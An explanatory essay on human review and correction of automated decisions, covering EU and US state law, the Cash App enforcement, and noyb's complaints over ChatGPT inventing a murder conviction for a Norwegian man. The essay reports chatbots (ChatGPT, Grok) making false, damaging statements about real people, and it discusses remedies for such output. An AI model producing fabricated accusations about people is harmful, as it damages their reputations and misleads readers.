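A human reviewer must do more than click "confirm". In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Meelo, in advice for companies that check customers' identities, notes that the EU's highest court ruled in late 2023 that a score can be an automated decision. The rules on automated decisions may therefore cover a firm even if an employee formally decides but in practice follows the score.

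Reviewers can also use AI to do their reviewing. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to grade ChatGPT's answers.

The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped the change from a compromise draft.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints. Platforms may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means", though software can still sort complaints and draft replies. The act exempts most small companies, so lawmakers did consider the burden, but they based the exemption on company size rather than the number of complaints.

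Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively, but it gives nobody a right to appeal. The words "when technically feasible" apply only to controls that the provider builds into the system. If a control can't be built in, the provider can specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. The duty therefore remains, even if some of the work shifts to that organisation.

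These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring.

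### Colorado, California and the objections from industry

Colorado came closest to accepting infeasibility as an excuse for not providing human review. Its 2024 AI act required companies to let people appeal adverse decisions about matters like jobs, loans and housing, with human review "if technically feasible". An expensive review is still technically feasible, so a company would have needed to explain why no person could judge the case.

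The law never took effect, so no court will settle what the phrase meant. Colorado postponed it from February to June 2026, and it faced a federal lawsuit and "significant industry criticism", according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

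Colorado's new AI law requires companies to explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and offer correction and "meaningful human review" in certain circumstances. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and that companies may get 60 days to fix a violation. A person therefore can't sue under this law if a company wrongly refuses them a review.

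California's rules on automated decisions apply from the same day. They let people opt out of having software make significant decisions about them, with some exceptions. For example, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026).

Appeals should cost most businesses less than opt-outs. If 2% of the ten million customers in the earlier example opted out, people would have to make 200,000 decisions a month. At 20 minutes each, the work would take about 510 people, compared with 30 for appeals. A company that calls human appeals unworkable should therefore explain how it would handle opt-outs.

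The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft rules in its February 2025 comments, arguing, among other things, that they conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions (CalChamber, 2025). That objection concerns the agency's legal powers and would be just as strong if human review cost nothing. To show that review is unworkable, a business would have to supply the inputs to the appeals formula.

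The California Privacy Protection Agency did make some concessions, including removing references to artificial intelligence to simplify the rules. When a commenter warned that this could create a loophole, the agency replied that the rules still cover any technology that uses personal information to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. It adopted the final version in July 2025 without substantive changes to the May draft, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*.

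### Payment disputes and the cost of delay

American payment companies have long had to repair individual errors in large numbers and by fixed deadlines. A federal rule called Regulation E generally gives customers the right to such repairs when they report an unauthorised electronic transfer.

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Investigate and decide | 10 business days after the report |
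| Finish a longer investigation | 45 days, if it gives provisional credit |
| Report the result | 3 business days after finishing |
| Correct an error | 1 business day after finding it |

Provisional credit means the company puts the disputed money back in the customer's account while it investigates. A company with a backlog can take longer, but it bears the cost of the delay, which gives it a financial reason to hire enough investigators.

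AI companies could do something similar. A firm that needs three weeks to review a frozen account could restore it in the meantime if the risk is low. It should not restore the account of someone it banned for planning violence, because that could do more harm than the delay.

The CFPB found that Block failed to give provisional credit for at least 153,866 claims of unauthorised card transfers that took more than ten business days to investigate. Block sometimes did not investigate reports at all, or denied refunds only because the transfer came from a device that the customer regularly used. Spending another hour on each of these claims would have cost about $8.2 million at the wages assumed earlier. Block's Cash App made about $4 billion in gross profit in 2023 alone, so Block could easily have afforded it.

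The January 2025 order required Block to explain most account restrictions within 24 hours, tell customers how to appeal, and decide appeals within ten business days. Block also had to have people available by phone for at least 12 hours a day. Its $45 million settlement with 46 state attorneys general in July 2026 raised that minimum to 13.5 hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumers Were Left High and Dry* (2026).

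### Correcting false statements about a person

The argument that oversight is infeasible is stronger when someone asks an AI company to correct what its model has said about them. Unlike a bank's database, a language model has no separate record for each person that an employee could edit.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over this. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes the first, which concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also block all other information about him.

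The second complaint involved Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the story included his real home town and the right number of sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) says OpenAI replied to him with a "template-answer".

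The *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a separate case in which OpenAI gave more detail. Someone in the Netherlands had asked for their personal data. OpenAI said its training data had no index of people, but it could search for a specific identifier like an email address. It found no match for this person's address, but acknowledged that such a search would miss other references to them. It promised to filter their verified data from future training.

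So OpenAI can do several things, even if it can't edit a fact directly.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Software blocks or changes a reply before the user sees it | A crude filter also blocks true information |
| Retrieval | The model looks up sources before it answers | It may not search, or the sources may be wrong |
| Fine-tuning or unlearning | Engineers train the existing model further to suppress a claim | The claim may return when someone words the question differently |
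| Retraining | Engineers build a new model from corrected data | It is very expensive, and the new model may invent something else |

ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI gave it web search, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), so retrieval seems to have worked for him. But noyb argues that the false data may still be in the model, and that he can't be certain it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

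Even retraining might not provide that certainty, because there was probably never a document that accused Holmen of murder. The model seems to have combined a few real details with a familiar kind of crime story, so OpenAI may have no false record to delete. Unlearning is also uncertain, because researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten information by training the model a little more.

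Filtering looks more practical than OpenAI suggested in the first case. A second model could check replies about the complainant and remove only his date of birth. This would leave the underlying model unchanged, and noyb argues that the GDPR's accuracy rule applies to internal data too. But it would stop most of the harm, which comes from other people reading the false statement.

A correction is also easy to test. OpenAI could ask its model 3,000 varied questions about Holmen, with software checking the answers and a person reading the doubtful ones. If the false story never appeared, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1 in 1,000 for questions of that kind. OpenAI would need to repeat the test for each new model, including versions without web search.

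German courts have focused on the AI output the public sees. A Hamburg court barred xAI from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact's funding, and xAI's chatbot Grok then answered correctly in a test described in heise online's *LG Hamburg*. The test suggests that xAI could act on the order, though one test is weak evidence. The Munich court that held Google liable for its AI summaries in June 2026 also ordered the company to stop spreading the false statements. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International.

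The human work is probably modest. Suppose OpenAI received 1,200 correction requests a week, one for every million weekly ChatGPT users. If a person spent an hour on each, checking the facts and testing the correction, the company would need 40 people. A public figure might ask it to suppress something true, so deciding what is false may take longer than the technical work.

Regulators have not yet decided whether OpenAI's approach is enough. Austria's authority tried to arrange a settlement in the first case, then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. The Irish regulator passed it to a complaints unit in January 2025, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Ireland also took the lead on the second case, the Holmen complaint. Both cases were still pending in autumn 2026, about two and a half years after the first complaint and 20 months after the second.

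### Repairing everyone's case together

One fault in an AI system can harm thousands of people in the same way. A firm that waits for complaints will investigate the same fault repeatedly and still miss most of the people affected. In group repair, the firm uses its records to find everyone affected and corrects their cases together.

Suppose a shop's chatbot told customers for three weeks that they had 14 days to return a faulty kettle, when the shop's policy allowed 30 days. The shop could repair the harm in five steps.

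1. Find when the fault began and ended by checking which version of the chatbot was running.
2. Search the logs for affected conversations. Suppose 60,000 conversations in those weeks mentioned returns, and software finds the wrong period in 9,000 of them.
3. Check the search. People read a random 300 of the 9,000, and 1,000 of the other 51,000. If four of those 1,000 also contain the error, the search has missed about 200 customers and needs improving.
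4. Write to everyone affected, correct the information and extend the deadline for returns. Nobody should have to file a claim.
5. Have people handle the exceptions, such as a customer who has already thrown the kettle away.

If each check takes two minutes and 600 customers need 15 minutes of individual help, the repair takes about 190 hours and costs about $10,000. Giving all 9,000 customers 15 minutes each would take 2,250 hours. If only 1% of them had complained, the shop would have heard from 90 people.

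Block has to do a version of this for Cash App. The CFPB order required Block to plan how it would identify every affected customer and to produce a final list showing the amount due to each. Payments began in June 2026, and customers did not need to submit a claim, according to OpenClassActions' *Cash App CFPB Settlement Checks Are Real* (2026). Block must pay between $75 million and $120 million in total.

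The order uses standard formulas so that nobody has to assess each customer's loss. Someone whose account Block froze for at least two weeks and then unfroze can receive a share of $50, if the account held at least $25. Compensation for missing provisional credit is interest at 30% a year, up to $50, or about $5.75 on $200 withheld for 35 days. These formulas make it possible to pay a very large group, but $50 is poor compensation for someone who missed a rent payment. A firm should let people with larger losses ask for an individual review.

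The repair was also slow. The order covers transactions going back to July 2019, so some customers waited nearly seven years. They might never have been paid, because the CFPB's new leadership cancelled several earlier settlements with other companies. The states' settlement requires Block to pay the customers even if the CFPB drops its order.

Repairing harm to a group of people depends on records. The CFPB found that Block had failed to keep evidence of its compliance for the required two years, and gaps like that make it harder to work out whom a company owes. An AI company may have good privacy reasons to delete chats quickly, but it could still keep a short record of each important decision, with the date, the model version, the outcome and a way to contact the person affected.

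Some harm also spreads beyond the person the record describes. In Holmen's case, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to have OpenAI notify everyone who had received the false output. OpenAI could search its stored conversations for his name together with the murder claim and send a correction to those accounts, without an employee reading anyone's chats. It could not reach people who had used ChatGPT without an account or had heard the story from someone else.
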